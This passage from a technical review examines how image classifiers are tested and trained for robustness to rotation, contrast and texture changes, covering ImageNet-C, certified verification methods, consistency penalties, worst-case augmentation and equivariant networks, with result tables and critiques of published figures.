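Wang and colleagues scale pixel values to between 0 and 1 and then apply x/2, x/4, 1 − x, (1 − x)/2 and (1 − x)/4. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a widely used benchmark, in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. It contains 75 altered versions of each ImageNet validation image, made by applying 15 types of corruption at five severities each. The types fall under noise, blur, weather and digital effects. Contrast is one of the digital effects, but rotation is not included.

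The formula and constants are in the code. YAMLE, a software library that adapts the original ImageNet-C code, moves each pixel towards the mean μ of its colour channel:

new value = (x − μ) × c + μ

The constant c is 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 for severities 1 to 5. The next table shows the results of both sets of formulas for a pixel value of 0.8 in an image whose mean is 0.5.

| Change | Pixel | Image mean | Pixel minus mean | Pixel divided by mean |
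|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| x/2 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 1.6 |
| x/4 | 0.2 | 0.125 | 0.075 | 1.6 |
| 1 − x | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.4 |
| (1 − x)/2 | 0.1 | 0.25 | −0.15 | 0.4 |
| (1 − x)/4 | 0.05 | 0.125 | −0.075 | 0.4 |
| ImageNet-C, severity 1 | 0.62 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 1.24 |
| ImageNet-C, severity 2 | 0.59 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 1.18 |
| ImageNet-C, severity 3 | 0.56 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 1.12 |
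| ImageNet-C, severity 4 | 0.53 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 1.06 |
| ImageNet-C, severity 5 | 0.515 | 0.5 | 0.015 | 1.03 |

ImageNet-C keeps the average brightness and shrinks each pixel's difference from it, as fog or a dirty lens might. Dividing pixel values by four shrinks that difference about as much as severities 2 and 3 do, but it also makes the image four times darker. The ratio of the pixel to the mean stays at 1.6, so the change is closer to dimming the lights than to lowering the contrast. The formula 1 − x inverts the image like a photographic negative, which keeps the full contrast but turns a yellow lemon blue. The other two formulas both invert and darken the image.

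A classifier that fails Wang and colleagues' contrast test may therefore be sensitive to darkness, reversed colours or both. Reporting accuracy separately for each formula would show which, but a single robust accuracy for the whole set does not.

Input normalization can also change the test. For most classifiers, preprocessing subtracts a fixed number from each pixel value and divides the result by another. If these numbers are 0.5 and 0.2, the unmodified pixel, x = 0.8, enters the network as 1.5, x/2 enters as −0.5, and x/4 and 1 − x both enter as −1.5. At ImageNet-C's contrast severity 5, the pixel enters as 0.075.

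Some programs instead normalize each image by its own mean and standard deviation. If the example image has a standard deviation of 0.2, the pixel's normalized value is 1.5 in the original, in x/2, in x/4 and at all five ImageNet-C severities, apart from rounding errors. It is −1.5 under the three reversed formulas. Wang and colleagues' six images therefore become only two different inputs, and a good score on the dark copies is due to the preprocessing.

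The order of the steps also matters, because the same line of code can test something different when it runs after normalization. If a tester halves the pixel's value after the fixed normalization, it falls from 1.5 to 0.75, which corresponds to a pixel of 0.65. This reduces contrast around 0.5 without darkening the image.

### Severity and how ImageNet-C combines it

Contrast severities depend on image size. For images of up to 32 pixels, such as those in CIFAR-10, YAMLE uses the constants 0.75, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.15. Severity 5 therefore keeps 15 per cent of the contrast on these images, compared with 5 per cent on larger ones. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), which introduced ImageNet-C, found that robustness on 32-pixel images did not predict robustness on larger ones.

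The label must still be correct at the strongest settings. Digital images usually store 256 levels per colour channel, and multiplying the contrast by 0.05 leaves about 13 of them. ImageNet-C then saves the images as lightly compressed JPEGs, which may remove some of the remaining detail. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for steering models' internal image features, leaves out severity 5 of every corruption because the damage often hides the object.

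Hendrycks and Dietterich combine the severities into a corruption error. It is the sum of a network's error rates at the five severities, divided by the same sum for AlexNet:

CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (the same sum for AlexNet)

Dividing a classifier's errors by AlexNet's stops hard corruptions from dominating the average over corruption types. On the contrast corruption, a standard ResNet-50 has a corruption error (CE) of 71 per cent. CE is averaged over severities, so it is neither R nor a measure of invariance.

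The CE also partly reflects clean accuracy. AlexNet and ResNet-50 have clean error rates of 43.5 and 23.9 per cent. If a corruption raised both by 30 points at every severity, ResNet-50's CE would be 53.9/73.5, or 73 per cent, and ResNet-50 would look more robust although both networks had lost the same amount of accuracy. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore define a relative CE, which subtracts each network's clean error first and would be 100 per cent here. On this measure, they found almost no progress from AlexNet to ResNet.

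### Removing texture, replacing it or setting it against shape

Wang and colleagues' texture test uses the Fourier transform to describe an image as a sum of wave patterns, then discards every pattern whose frequency is above a radius r of 12, 10, 8 or 6. If r counts waves across the image, a radius of 12 keeps about 58 per cent of the patterns in a 28-pixel MNIST digit, and a radius of 6 keeps about 14 per cent. The finest pattern left at radius 6 repeats every 4.7 pixels. On a 224-pixel photograph, the finest pattern left at the same radius would repeat only every 37 pixels, which makes the test much harsher. A radius of 48 on the photograph would be equivalent to a radius of 6 on the digit.

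The method is simple and needs no second image, but it softens shapes along with texture because sharp outlines contain high frequencies too. The abrupt cut-off also adds faint ripples next to strong edges. Gaussian blur avoids the ripples by fading out the high frequencies gradually, but it still softens shapes.

Style transfer instead replaces a photograph's texture with the colours and brushstrokes of a painting, while keeping the large shapes. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues used this method in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019). The true label should stay the same, so a tester can compute R and G as usual. But the result depends on the painting and on the algorithm, which may bend outlines or hide small objects. The test is more trustworthy if testers use several paintings for each photograph and check that people still recognise the objects.

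The same paper also describes images whose shape and texture point to different classes, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. Neither answer is simply wrong, so these images can't give a robust accuracy. The usual score is the shape bias:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Suppose a classifier gives the shape class for 30 of 100 images, the texture class for 50 and some other class for 20. Its shape bias is 30/80, or 37.5 per cent. If it instead gave some other class for 98 images and the shape and texture classes for one each, its shape bias would be 50 per cent, based on only two images. The share of images given either the shape or the texture class should therefore appear next to the score.

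Removing high frequencies shows whether a classifier can recognise objects without fine detail. Style transfer shows whether it can recognise them when the detail is misleading. The conflicting images show whether it follows shape or texture when the two disagree. A classifier could follow texture on these images and still recognise objects well from shape alone.

### Certified tests

Testing a grid of angles gives only an upper limit on R for a continuous range, however fine the grid, because an untested angle might still cause an error. A certified test gives a lower limit because it counts an image only if a proof shows that the classifier labels it correctly at every angle in the range.

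DeepG (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) bounds each pixel's value from above and below with linear functions of the rotation angle, since the exact values follow complicated curves. A second program then calculates, layer by layer, what logits such pixels could produce. If the correct class always has the highest logit, the image is certified. The bounds become loose over a wide range of angles. In a comparison by Li and colleagues, DeepG certified 62.5 per cent of CIFAR-10 images for rotations within 10 degrees but only 10.6 per cent within 30 degrees. They allowed it 1,000 seconds per image and reported that it could not handle ImageNet.

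Li and colleagues' own method, TSS, surrounds the classifier with random noise. For rotation it works as follows:

1. Rotate the image to many angles in the range.
2. At each angle, add random noise to the pixels thousands of times, classify every noisy copy and take the most common label.
3. From the vote, calculate a distance within which no pixel change can alter this majority label.
4. Calculate the largest pixel distance between any angle in the range and the nearest angle tested.
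5. Certify the image if the label is correct at every tested angle and the distance in step 4 is smaller than all those in step 3.

The safe distance in step 3 is

ρ = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the noise strength, p₁ is a lower limit on the share of votes for the leading label, p₂ is an upper limit for its nearest rival, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, ρ is 0.64 for shares of 90 and 10 per cent and 1.16 for shares of 99 and 1 per cent. The tester can therefore leave larger gaps between angles when the vote is clearer.

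Contrast is easier because two contrast changes in a row are equivalent to a single change. For example, halving the pixel values twice is the same as dividing them by four. The program can therefore sample random contrast and brightness changes instead of pixel noise and get a safe range of contrast directly, with no gaps to fill.

The table gives certified accuracy next to the lowest accuracy that Li and colleagues' attacks produced on the same smoothed classifier. The true R on these test images lies between the two, barring errors in the certificates. Each certificate is computed from random samples and has up to a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong. The contrast test varies contrast and brightness together.

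| Test | Range | Certified | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST rotation | ±50° | 97.4% | 98.2% |
| CIFAR-10 rotation | ±10° | 70.6% | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-10 rotation | ±30° | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| ImageNet rotation | ±30° | 30.4% | 37.8% |
| CIFAR-10 contrast | ±40% | 82.4% | 85.8% |
| ImageNet contrast | ±40% | 61.4% | 68.4% |

Certification usually took less than 200 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and between 200 and 2,000 seconds on ImageNet. It also lowers accuracy, because the proof applies to the majority vote over noisy copies and not to the original network. For ImageNet rotation, the smoothed classifier had a clean accuracy of 46.2 per cent, compared with 74.4 per cent for an ordinary network. Under the rotation attacks, the ordinary network still classified 37.0 per cent of the images correctly, almost as many as the smoothed one, so certification made R certain but hardly improved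 it. The contrast attacks reduced the ordinary ImageNet network's accuracy to zero, so there certification improved R as well as making it certain.

In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) present Super-DeepG, which builds on DeepG by tightening the straight-line limits and running on graphics processors. They report that it is more precise and faster than earlier tools.

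*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) extends certification to camera movements in three dimensions. For a camera roll of 0 to 5 degrees, which amounts to a plain rotation, it certified 61 per cent of cases on MNIST, 69 per cent on CIFAR-10 and none on GTSRB, a set of traffic signs. Calculating the pixel limits took a reported 1,859 seconds on CIFAR-10, and checking the GTSRB networks took 5,324 seconds. The paper treats the GTSRB result as a sign that the networks are fragile. That may be right, but 178 of the traffic-sign checks ran out of time, and failure to certify a case does not show that the classifier gets it wrong.

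### What to report

A curve of accuracy at each angle or contrast level shows where failures begin, which a single number for the whole range does not. A second curve can show R for all angles up to each point. If some images are misclassified at small angles but classified correctly at larger ones, accuracy at 30 degrees may look acceptable while R for the range up to 30 degrees is already low.

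Two kinds of chance variation affect every point on these curves. One comes from training, since the same recipe with different random starting weights gives a different network. In Wang and colleagues' MNIST contrast test, two consistency penalties reached average robust accuracies of 88.4 and 87.2 per cent, with spreads between runs of 4.5 and 9.6 points. Their order could easily reverse in another set of runs, and a single run per method would not have shown how uncertain the ranking was.

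The other comes from the choice of test images. For a share p measured on n images, an approximate 95 per cent confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Li and colleagues used 500 test images, so the confidence interval for their 30.4 per cent result on ImageNet runs from about 26 to 34 per cent. The sample size in this calculation is the number of original photographs. Making five rotated copies of each of 1,000 photographs does not give 5,000 independent images, because a photograph that is hard to classify at one angle tends to be hard at others.

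When two classifiers are tested on the same photographs, the comparison should use the images on which they differ. Suppose their robust accuracies on 1,000 images are 70 and 67 per cent, with 50 images that only the first classifies correctly under every change tested and 20 that only the second does. If the two results are treated as separate samples, the difference of 3 points has a standard error of 2.1 and could be chance. The paired calculation gives a standard error of 0.8, so the difference is unlikely to be chance.

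A report should state which transformations the network was trained on. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on ImageNet-C's corruptions, and to say so if they do, but allow ordinary cropping and mirroring. Wang and colleagues hold out only part of each set of transformations. They train their networks on rotations of 0 and 60 degrees and use 15, 30 and 45 degrees only in the test. For contrast, they train on the original images and their negatives and use the darker versions only in the test.

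Testing on held-out angles that lie between the training angles shows whether a network can interpolate between familiar rotations, but not whether it can handle an unfamiliar kind of change. The noise experiments with human observers suggest that the latter is much harder. A tester can measure both by reporting R separately for the transformations used in training, new strengths of the same change, and kinds of change absent from training.

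## What do augmentation, worst-case augmentation and consistency penalties change?

Augmentation, worst-case augmentation and consistency penalties nearly always raise robust accuracy. Their effect on invariance scores varies more and depends on which transformations were used in training. Wang and colleagues measured robust accuracy and invariance in 2020 with their texture, rotation and contrast sets. They trained LeNet, a small convolutional network from the 1990s, on MNIST, and ResNet18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10.

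### Five ways to train the same network

- **No augmentation** uses only the original images.
- **Vanilla augmentation** adds copies made with one extreme member of the set: a rotation of 60 degrees, the photographic negative, or the strongest removal of texture.
- **Vanilla augmentation with a penalty** also adds the simplest consistency penalty, the squared distance between the logits for an image and for its copy.
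- **Worst-case augmentation** tries every member of the set on each image and trains on the copy with the highest loss.
- **Worst-case augmentation with a penalty** adds the squared distance between the logits for the original and for that copy.

Wang and colleagues turned off the usual data augmentation for CIFAR-10 and batch normalization, which rescales activations during training, so the CIFAR-10 accuracies are low for a ResNet18. For each penalized method, they tried nine penalty weights between 0.0001 and 10,000 and reported the one with the best robust accuracy. This slightly favors the penalized methods, which could matter for gaps of a tenth of a point but hardly for gaps of several points.

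The first table gives the results on MNIST. C and R are percentages, and S is the nearest-neighbour invariance score.

| Training | Texture C | R | S | Rotation C | R | S | Contrast C | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.20 | 98.33 | 0.924 | 99.20 | 28.90 | 0.206 | 99.20 | 25.95 | 0.207 |
| Vanilla | 99.23 | 99.02 | 0.992 | 98.99 | 93.64 | 0.583 | 98.90 | 95.43 | 0.375 |
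| Vanilla + penalty | 99.08 | 99.05 | 1.000 | 99.30 | 95.26 | 0.654 | 99.37 | 97.38 | 0.413 |
| Worst-case | 99.19 | 99.00 | 0.998 | 94.66 | 94.03 | 0.643 | 84.00 | 80.80 | 0.378 |
| Worst-case + penalty | 99.11 | 99.09 | 1.000 | 99.35 | 98.82 | 0.929 | 99.38 | 98.93 | 0.889 |

The second gives the results on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Texture C | R | S | Rotation C | R | S | Contrast C | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
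| None | 70.13 | 32.19 | 0.714 | 70.13 | 8.71 | 0.502 | 70.13 | 20.79 | 0.340 |
| Vanilla | 66.01 | 59.49 | 1.000 | 73.78 | 43.99 | 0.617 | 74.52 | 63.72 | 0.441 |
| Vanilla + penalty | 65.71 | 62.59 | 1.000 | 68.15 | 51.66 | 0.852 | 77.42 | 68.67 | 0.535 |
| Worst-case | 60.49 | 58.14 | 1.000 | 71.40 | 60.09 | 0.917 | 73.87 | 67.08 | 0.479 |
| Worst-case + penalty | 66.30 | 63.58 | 1.000 | 76.06 | 64.86 | 0.924 | 74.89 | 63.26 | 0.374 |

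For vanilla augmentation with a penalty on CIFAR-10 contrast, the paper's longer results table gives a robust accuracy of 68.67 per cent, but its shorter one gives 63.25. The table above uses 68.67. The other figure is probably a copying error, because the longer table gives 63.25 for a different penalty.

On MNIST rotation, the network trained with vanilla augmentation and the one trained with worst-case augmentation and the penalty have almost the same clean accuracy, 98.99 and 99.35 per cent. Their robust accuracies are about five points apart, at 93.64 and 98.82 per cent, but their invariance scores are 0.583 and 0.929. By the limits derived earlier, label agreement is between 93.6 and 94.7 per cent for the first network and between 98.8 and 99.5 per cent for the second, a difference of at most 6 percentage points. Most of the gap between the invariance scores therefore comes from changes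 in the outputs that don't change the predicted label.

In Wang and colleagues' two tables, adding the consistency penalty raised robust accuracy in 11 of the 12 comparisons, and by more than four points in six of them. It lowered robust accuracy only for worst-case augmentation on CIFAR-10 contrast. These results seem to contradict the paper's conclusion that there is no clear difference in worst-case performance between the augmentation methods and their penalized versions.

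### What the worst-case networks had already seen

The networks that scored 0.583 and 0.929 differ in both their augmentation and their use of the penalty. The first used vanilla augmentation, which trains only on the extremes, so the rotations of 15, 30 and 45 degrees are new to it in the test. The second used the penalty and worst-case augmentation, which draws on all five angles, so it is tested on no new angles.

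Adding a consistency penalty without changing the training transformations has effects that vary widely from case to case. It raises the score of worst-case augmentation from 0.643 to 0.929 on MNIST rotation, but only from 0.917 to 0.924 on CIFAR-10 rotation. If the score is a count out of 2,500 places, as the printed decimals suggest, the CIFAR-10 rotation gain is 18 places. On CIFAR-10 contrast, the penalty lowers the score from 0.479 to 0.374.

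Among the networks trained only on the extremes, the penalty helps on every rotation and contrast test. The largest gain is on CIFAR-10 rotation, from 0.617 to 0.852. Worst-case augmentation over all five angles, without a penalty, gives a larger gain on that test, from 0.617 to 0.917. But this comparison also mixes two causes, because worst-case augmentation both uses more angles and selects the hardest copy each time. The experiment did not include a network trained on random draws from all five angles, which would separate these causes.

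We can learn little about the penalty's effect on invariance from texture changes. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with vanilla augmentation already has an invariance score of 0.9996, which leaves almost no room for improvement. Its robust accuracy is only 59.49 per cent, and the penalty raises this to 62.59 per cent.

On MNIST rotation, worst-case augmentation without a penalty does worse on upright images than on tilted ones, which robust accuracy doesn't show. In the run that the appendix reports in detail, accuracy was 94.66 per cent on upright images and 98.27 per cent on average over all five angles, so the four tilted versions averaged 99.2 per cent. About nine tenths of the images that counted as failures in R were misclassified when upright. This is probably because the method trains on one copy of each image at a time and often doesn't choose the upright one. The penalty keeps upright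 images in training by comparing each chosen copy with its original, and accuracy on upright images with the penalty was 99.35 per cent.

### The case where the penalty lowered the score

Wang and colleagues attribute the low scores on CIFAR-10 contrast to the search for the worst case, which mostly chooses the darkest copies because dividing pixel values by four squeezes them together and makes a photograph hard to recognize. They found that the search chose each texture and rotation transformation about equally often, but chose the two half-strength contrast versions only 10 to 15 per cent as often as the two quarter-strength ones. In their view, worst-case augmentation with the penalty then works much like vanilla augmentation with the penalty, but without the benefit of training on a well-chosen extreme.

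This could explain why the network scored 0.374, while vanilla augmentation with the penalty scored 0.535. It does not explain why adding the penalty made worst-case augmentation worse, because the version without a penalty uses the same kind of search and scored 0.479. It also does not explain why the same contrast set gave 0.889 on MNIST. Chance may also have contributed, since the CIFAR-10 figures seem to come from one run each. The CIFAR-10 figures match those in the appendix, apart from the copying slip, but the MNIST figures do not.

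### Two pairs of tables that disagree

For worst-case augmentation on MNIST contrast, the main table gives a clean accuracy of 84.00 per cent, a robust accuracy of 80.80 per cent and a score of 0.378. The appendix gives 53.60 per cent, 44.70 per cent and 0.221. The most likely explanation is that the main table averages three runs and the appendix reports one of them. Several of the main table's MNIST figures match those that Wang and colleagues published in 2022 as averages of three runs. The main table's rotation scores are also multiples of 1/7,500, which is consistent with averaging three scores that are multiples of 1/2,500, as those in the appendix are.

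On that reading, the other two runs must have averaged 99.2 per cent clean accuracy, 98.9 per cent robust accuracy and an invariance score of about 0.46. Their robust accuracy matched the penalized network's, so the penalty would not have improved robust accuracy in a successful run, though it nearly doubled the invariance score. It may also have prevented the kind of failure seen in the third run.

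The other conflict concerns ImageNet-C, where results are usually summarized as mCE, the average of the corruption errors over the 15 types of corruption. Lower is better. The networks in this test were trained with texture removal at radii from 20 to 40. In the 2020 summary table, worst-case augmentation has an mCE of 74.8 without the penalty and 64.6 with it, but the detailed table in the appendix lists 64.6 without the penalty and 73.9 with it. The penalty therefore lowers mCE by about ten points in the first table and raises it by about nine in the second. The 2022 paper reports 64.6 for the penalized version, which suggests that the labels are swapped in the appendix, but it omits the unpenalized version.

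The 64.6 would narrowly beat the 64.9 from the best version of AugMix, a method that blends several altered copies of each image. However, Wang and colleagues took the rival results from an earlier paper and got their own after further training with a falling learning rate, so a lead of 0.3 points is weak evidence of which method is better.

### The 2022 repeat

The 2022 version of the experiment did not reproduce the large effect on CIFAR-10 rotation. The table compares the two versions, with the 2022 scores converted to the same 0-to-1 scale.

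| Training | C, 2020 | C, 2022 | R, 2020 | R, 2022 | Score, 2020 | Score, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1 | 88.5 | 8.7 | 15.3 | 0.502 | 0.473 |
| Vanilla | 73.8 | 81.1 | 44.0 | 49.0 | 0.617 | 0.546 |
| Vanilla + penalty | 68.2 | 78.1 | 51.7 | 51.1 | 0.852 | 0.552 |

In 2022, the penalty raised the score by 0.006, less than the spread between runs, which was 0.020 for vanilla augmentation and 0.016 with the penalty. Wang and colleagues had changed several parts of the set-up:

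- **The baseline.** Clean accuracy without rotated training images rose from 70.1 to 88.5 per cent. The 2022 description of the set-up no longer excludes batch normalization and the usual augmentation, so they had probably restored at least one of them.
- **The penalty weights.** They tried eight weights between 0.0000001 and 1, where the 2020 search had gone up to 10,000.
- **The number of runs.** They averaged three runs for each method.
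- **The methods.** They trained every augmented network in this comparison on the two extremes only, left out worst-case augmentation and tested six kinds of penalty.

If the 2020 search had settled on a weight above 1, the narrower range alone could explain the difference. The stronger baseline could also explain it.

The squared penalty still helped somewhat on the other CIFAR-10 tests. On contrast, it raised robust accuracy from 77.7 to 83.4 per cent and the score from 0.675 to 0.713. On texture, it raised robust accuracy from 76.5 to 79.4 per cent and the score from 0.941 to 1, but clean accuracy fell from 86.3 to 82.0 per cent.

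Some of the other penalties lowered the invariance score without harming robust accuracy. On MNIST rotation, a penalty based on cosine similarity left robust accuracy at 93.5 per cent, against 93.6 for vanilla augmentation, but lowered the score from 0.583 to 0.291. Cosine similarity ignores the lengths of the logit vectors, whereas the score uses L1 distance, which is sensitive to length. The penalty can therefore make outputs more similar by its own measure while letting their lengths drift apart, which lowers the score.

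### Random copies or the worst of ten

Engstrom and colleagues tested augmentation on ImageNet as well as on smaller images, but they did not measure an invariance score. They compared standard training with two methods that use rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of about a tenth of the image. The first method applies a new random combination to every training image at each step. The second, worst-of-10, is their form of worst-case augmentation and uses ten random draws per image. R in the table is accuracy on the worst of the 775 combinations in their grid.

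| Images | Training | C | One random change | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | 99.31 | 94.23 | 26.02 |
| MNIST | Random | 99.53 | 99.35 | 95.79 |
| MNIST | Worst-of-10 | 99.48 | 99.37 | 97.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 92.62 | 60.93 | 2.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random | 90.02 | 90.92 | 58.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | Worst-of-10 | 91.34 | 92.35 | 69.17 |
| ImageNet | Standard | 75.96 | 63.39 | 31.42 |
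| ImageNet | Random | 65.96 | 68.60 | 32.90 |
| ImageNet | Worst-of-10 | 76.14 | 73.19 | 52.76 |

Random augmentation solves most of the problem on MNIST and much of it on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it raises robust accuracy by only 1.5 points and lowers clean accuracy by ten. The share of correct but fragile answers, C − R, falls from 44.5 to 33.1 per cent, mostly because the network classifies fewer upright photographs correctly. Worst-of-10 training raises robust accuracy on ImageNet by 21 points with no loss of clean accuracy.

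Worst-of-10 training is about six times slower because it uses ten forward passes to choose a copy and one backward pass to learn from it, instead of one of each. Widening the training range to 40 degrees, while still testing up to 30, raised robust accuracy slightly on CIFAR-10, to 71.15 per cent, but lowered it on ImageNet, to 50.23 per cent.

Engstrom and colleagues further increased robust accuracy after training by classifying several slightly rotated and shifted versions of each test image and taking the most common label. Together with worst-of-10 training, this vote brought robust accuracy to 82 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 56 per cent on ImageNet. Voting does not replace that training, since it reduced the standard MNIST network's robust accuracy from 26.0 to 18.8 per cent.

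### Penalties with random and worst-case copies

Yang and colleagues added consistency penalties to both methods, using nearly the same range of rotations and shifts and the same grid size. Their penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted probabilities for an image and for its transformed copy. They trained a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, which contains house-number digits cropped from street photographs. The table shows averages over five training runs. The last two rows show a group-equivariant network, whose layers are equivariant to quarter turns, mirror reflections and shifts.

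| Network and training | CIFAR-10 C | R | SVHN C | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, standard | 92.11 | 9.52 | 95.48 | 18.85 |
| Ordinary, random copies | 89.93 | 58.29 | 93.97 | 82.60 |
| Ordinary, random copies + penalty | 89.33 | 73.50 | 96.16 | 90.69 |
| Ordinary, worst-of-10 | 91.76 | 71.17 | 96.03 | 90.35 |
| Ordinary, worst-of-10 + penalty | 90.41 | 77.47 | 96.13 | 92.71 |
| Group-equivariant, standard | 93.39 | 16.85 | 96.07 | 25.12 |
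| Group-equivariant, random copies | 93.08 | 71.64 | 95.05 | 84.90 |

With random copies, the penalty raises robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 15 points, slightly above worst-of-10 training without a penalty and with much less computation. The classification loss uses only the untransformed images, so the network learns to recognize cats from upright ones, and only the penalty trains it to give rotated cats the same output. Adding labels for the rotated copies changed the result by only 0.3 points.

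The gain on top of worst-of-10 training is smaller, 6.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.4 on SVHN. The CIFAR-10 gain is close to the 4.8 points that Wang and colleagues found in 2020 when they added their penalty to worst-case augmentation on CIFAR-10 rotation. The two groups used different penalties, networks and transformation sets, and both found that a penalty improves robust accuracy on rotated CIFAR-10 images. Yang and colleagues chose the penalty weight by accuracy on the test grid, which slightly inflates the penalized networks' scores, but the penalties beat unpenalized training over a wide range of weights. Larger weights mainly reduced clean accuracy.

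They also trained with copies found by five steps of gradient search. These copies worked at least as well in training as the worst of ten random ones, even though gradient search is poor at finding the worst transformation in a test. Training copies apparently need to be hard, but they don't have to be the hardest possible. The best network trained with gradient search reached 78.93 per cent on CIFAR-10.

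### What the theory supports

Yang and colleagues also prove that a classifier can be robust to rotations and shifts without losing accuracy on ordinary images. They assume that images fall into separate families, each containing versions of one picture, and that the label does not depend on which version appears. If a classifier gives different outputs within a family, replacing them all with the best one lowers the worst-case loss without raising the ordinary loss. With unlimited data and a network flexible enough to represent every invariant function, the classifier that is best in the worst case is therefore also best on ordinary images.

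SVHN fits this prediction, since clean accuracy rose from 95.48 per cent to more than 96 with the penalties. House numbers in street photographs are naturally tilted, so learning to handle tilt also helps with the unmodified test images. On CIFAR-10, where the photographs are mostly upright, clean accuracy fell by about two points, which the theorem does not rule out for a finite training set. Such a loss is not inevitable, since Wang and colleagues found that worst-case augmentation with the squared penalty raised the clean accuracy of three ResNets on CIFAR-100 by 0.8 to 1.6 points.

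The 2022 paper gives a mathematical argument of its own for consistency penalties, in the form of an upper limit on the robust error, 1 − R, that a classifier will have on new images:

robust error ≤ training error + Σᵢ ‖f(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ′)‖₁ + φ

Here xᵢ′ is the copy of training image xᵢ with the highest loss, f gives the outputs, and φ is a margin for chance that shrinks as the training set grows. A consistency penalty reduces the middle term, though it may measure distance differently. The result depends mainly on three assumptions. First, each copy's output must be closer to its own original's than to any other image's, which held for only 0.5 per cent of the images in the MNIST network trained without augmentation. Second, the shift in the data that does the most harm on the training images must also do the most harm on new images. Third, the output for the correct class must be at least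 1 for every image under every transformation. A softmax probability cannot exceed 1, so a softmax classifier meets this third condition only if it always gives the correct class a probability of exactly 1, which means it makes no training errors.

Even if the assumptions hold, the limit is too loose to use as a guarantee, because its middle term is a sum over all training images rather than an average. For 1,000 MNIST images and the best penalized network, the same kind of sum was 1,084, but an error rate can't exceed 1. The formula is a reason to try the penalty, but the evidence that it works comes from the experiments.

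### Augmentation or a network built for rotation

A group-equivariant network's response to rotation follows from its design rather than from its training examples, but its guarantee covers quarter turns, and Yang and colleagues test tilts of up to 30 degrees. In their table, the network has a robust accuracy of only 16.85 per cent on CIFAR-10 when trained without rotated images. Training with randomly rotated copies raises this to 71.64 per cent, well above the ordinary network's 58.29, but the ordinary network with a consistency penalty does slightly better. On SVHN, the ordinary network with the penalty leads by almost six points.

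Yang and colleagues also tried correcting the image before classifying it. One network estimated the rotation and shift, and a second classified the straightened image. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 83 to 84 per cent when the program subtracted the estimate from the known test transformation and applied the difference to the original image, which was then transformed only once. Robust accuracy fell to 43 to 45 per cent when the program straightened the already rotated image, as it would have to in practice. The second transformation adds more empty border and loses more of the picture.

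The two approaches can be combined. Wang and colleagues tested networks at angles from 60 degrees anticlockwise to 60 degrees clockwise, in steps of 15, and averaged the accuracies. Worst-case augmentation with the penalty raised the average from 45.4 to 71.1 per cent for an ordinary ResNet and from 38.5 to 73.8 per cent for a group-equivariant one. For an Equivariant Transformer, which estimates an image's rotation and corrects for it, the average rose only from 56.9 to 57.7 per cent. Vanilla augmentation with the penalty raised it to 65.1 per cent.

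Comparisons from 2026 are more favourable to equivariant networks, mostly because they test the rotations these networks are built for. *GC-LIF* (2026) tested networks under quarter turns and mirror reflections. Ordinary convolutional networks trained only on upright images lost between 19 and 59 points of accuracy when the test included quarter turns. Across all eight combinations of quarter turns and reflections, training on transformed copies raised an ordinary network's accuracy from 38.4 to 93.6 per cent on MNIST and from 46.6 to 73.5 per cent on CIFAR-10. On all five datasets, group-equivariant networks trained without rotated images still had higher average accuracy under quarter turns than ordinary networks trained with them, and the difference was statistically clear on three.

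*Rotation Equivariant Mamba for Vision Tasks* (2026) reports a similar result for VMamba, a recent type of image network, on a hundred ImageNet classes. Training with rotations of up to 180 degrees in either direction reduced its accuracy on upright images from 87.96 to 86.50 per cent, and its accuracy still varied between 85.00 and 86.50 per cent across the four quarter turns. The equivariant version stayed between 88.44 and 88.58 per cent, whatever rotations the training included.

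*Benefit of Structured Representations* (2026) reports only clean accuracy, measured on ordinary validation images. On photographs of pet breeds, a ConvNeXt network was 56.1 per cent accurate. Augmentation with quarter turns lowered this to 47.0, while a version equivariant to quarter turns reached 71.4. Pets in photographs are nearly always upright, so the augmented network presumably used capacity on orientations that were absent from the test. The equivariant network shares its filters between orientations, so it doesn't have to learn each orientation separately.

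These 2026 results compare equivariant networks only with plain augmentation, so they don't show whether a consistency penalty would close the gap, as it did for small tilts in 2019.

*Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance* (2025) starts ordinary MNIST networks close to an exactly equivariant one and tracks their weights during training. With a strong penalty, the weights stayed close to the equivariant solution with or without augmentation. With a moderate penalty, they stayed close only if the training images included quarter-turn rotations; otherwise, they drifted considerably. Augmentation and the penalty therefore support each other here, although this penalty acts on the weights rather than the outputs.

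Augmentation can make a network's features less sensitive to rotation while keeping information about the angle. *SEIS* (2026) scores invariance and equivariance separately at each layer. Training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with rotations and related changes made its features vary less under those changes. It also raised the equivariance score from about 0.45 to 0.62, meaning that the remaining variation became more predictable.

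### Angles and changes outside the training set

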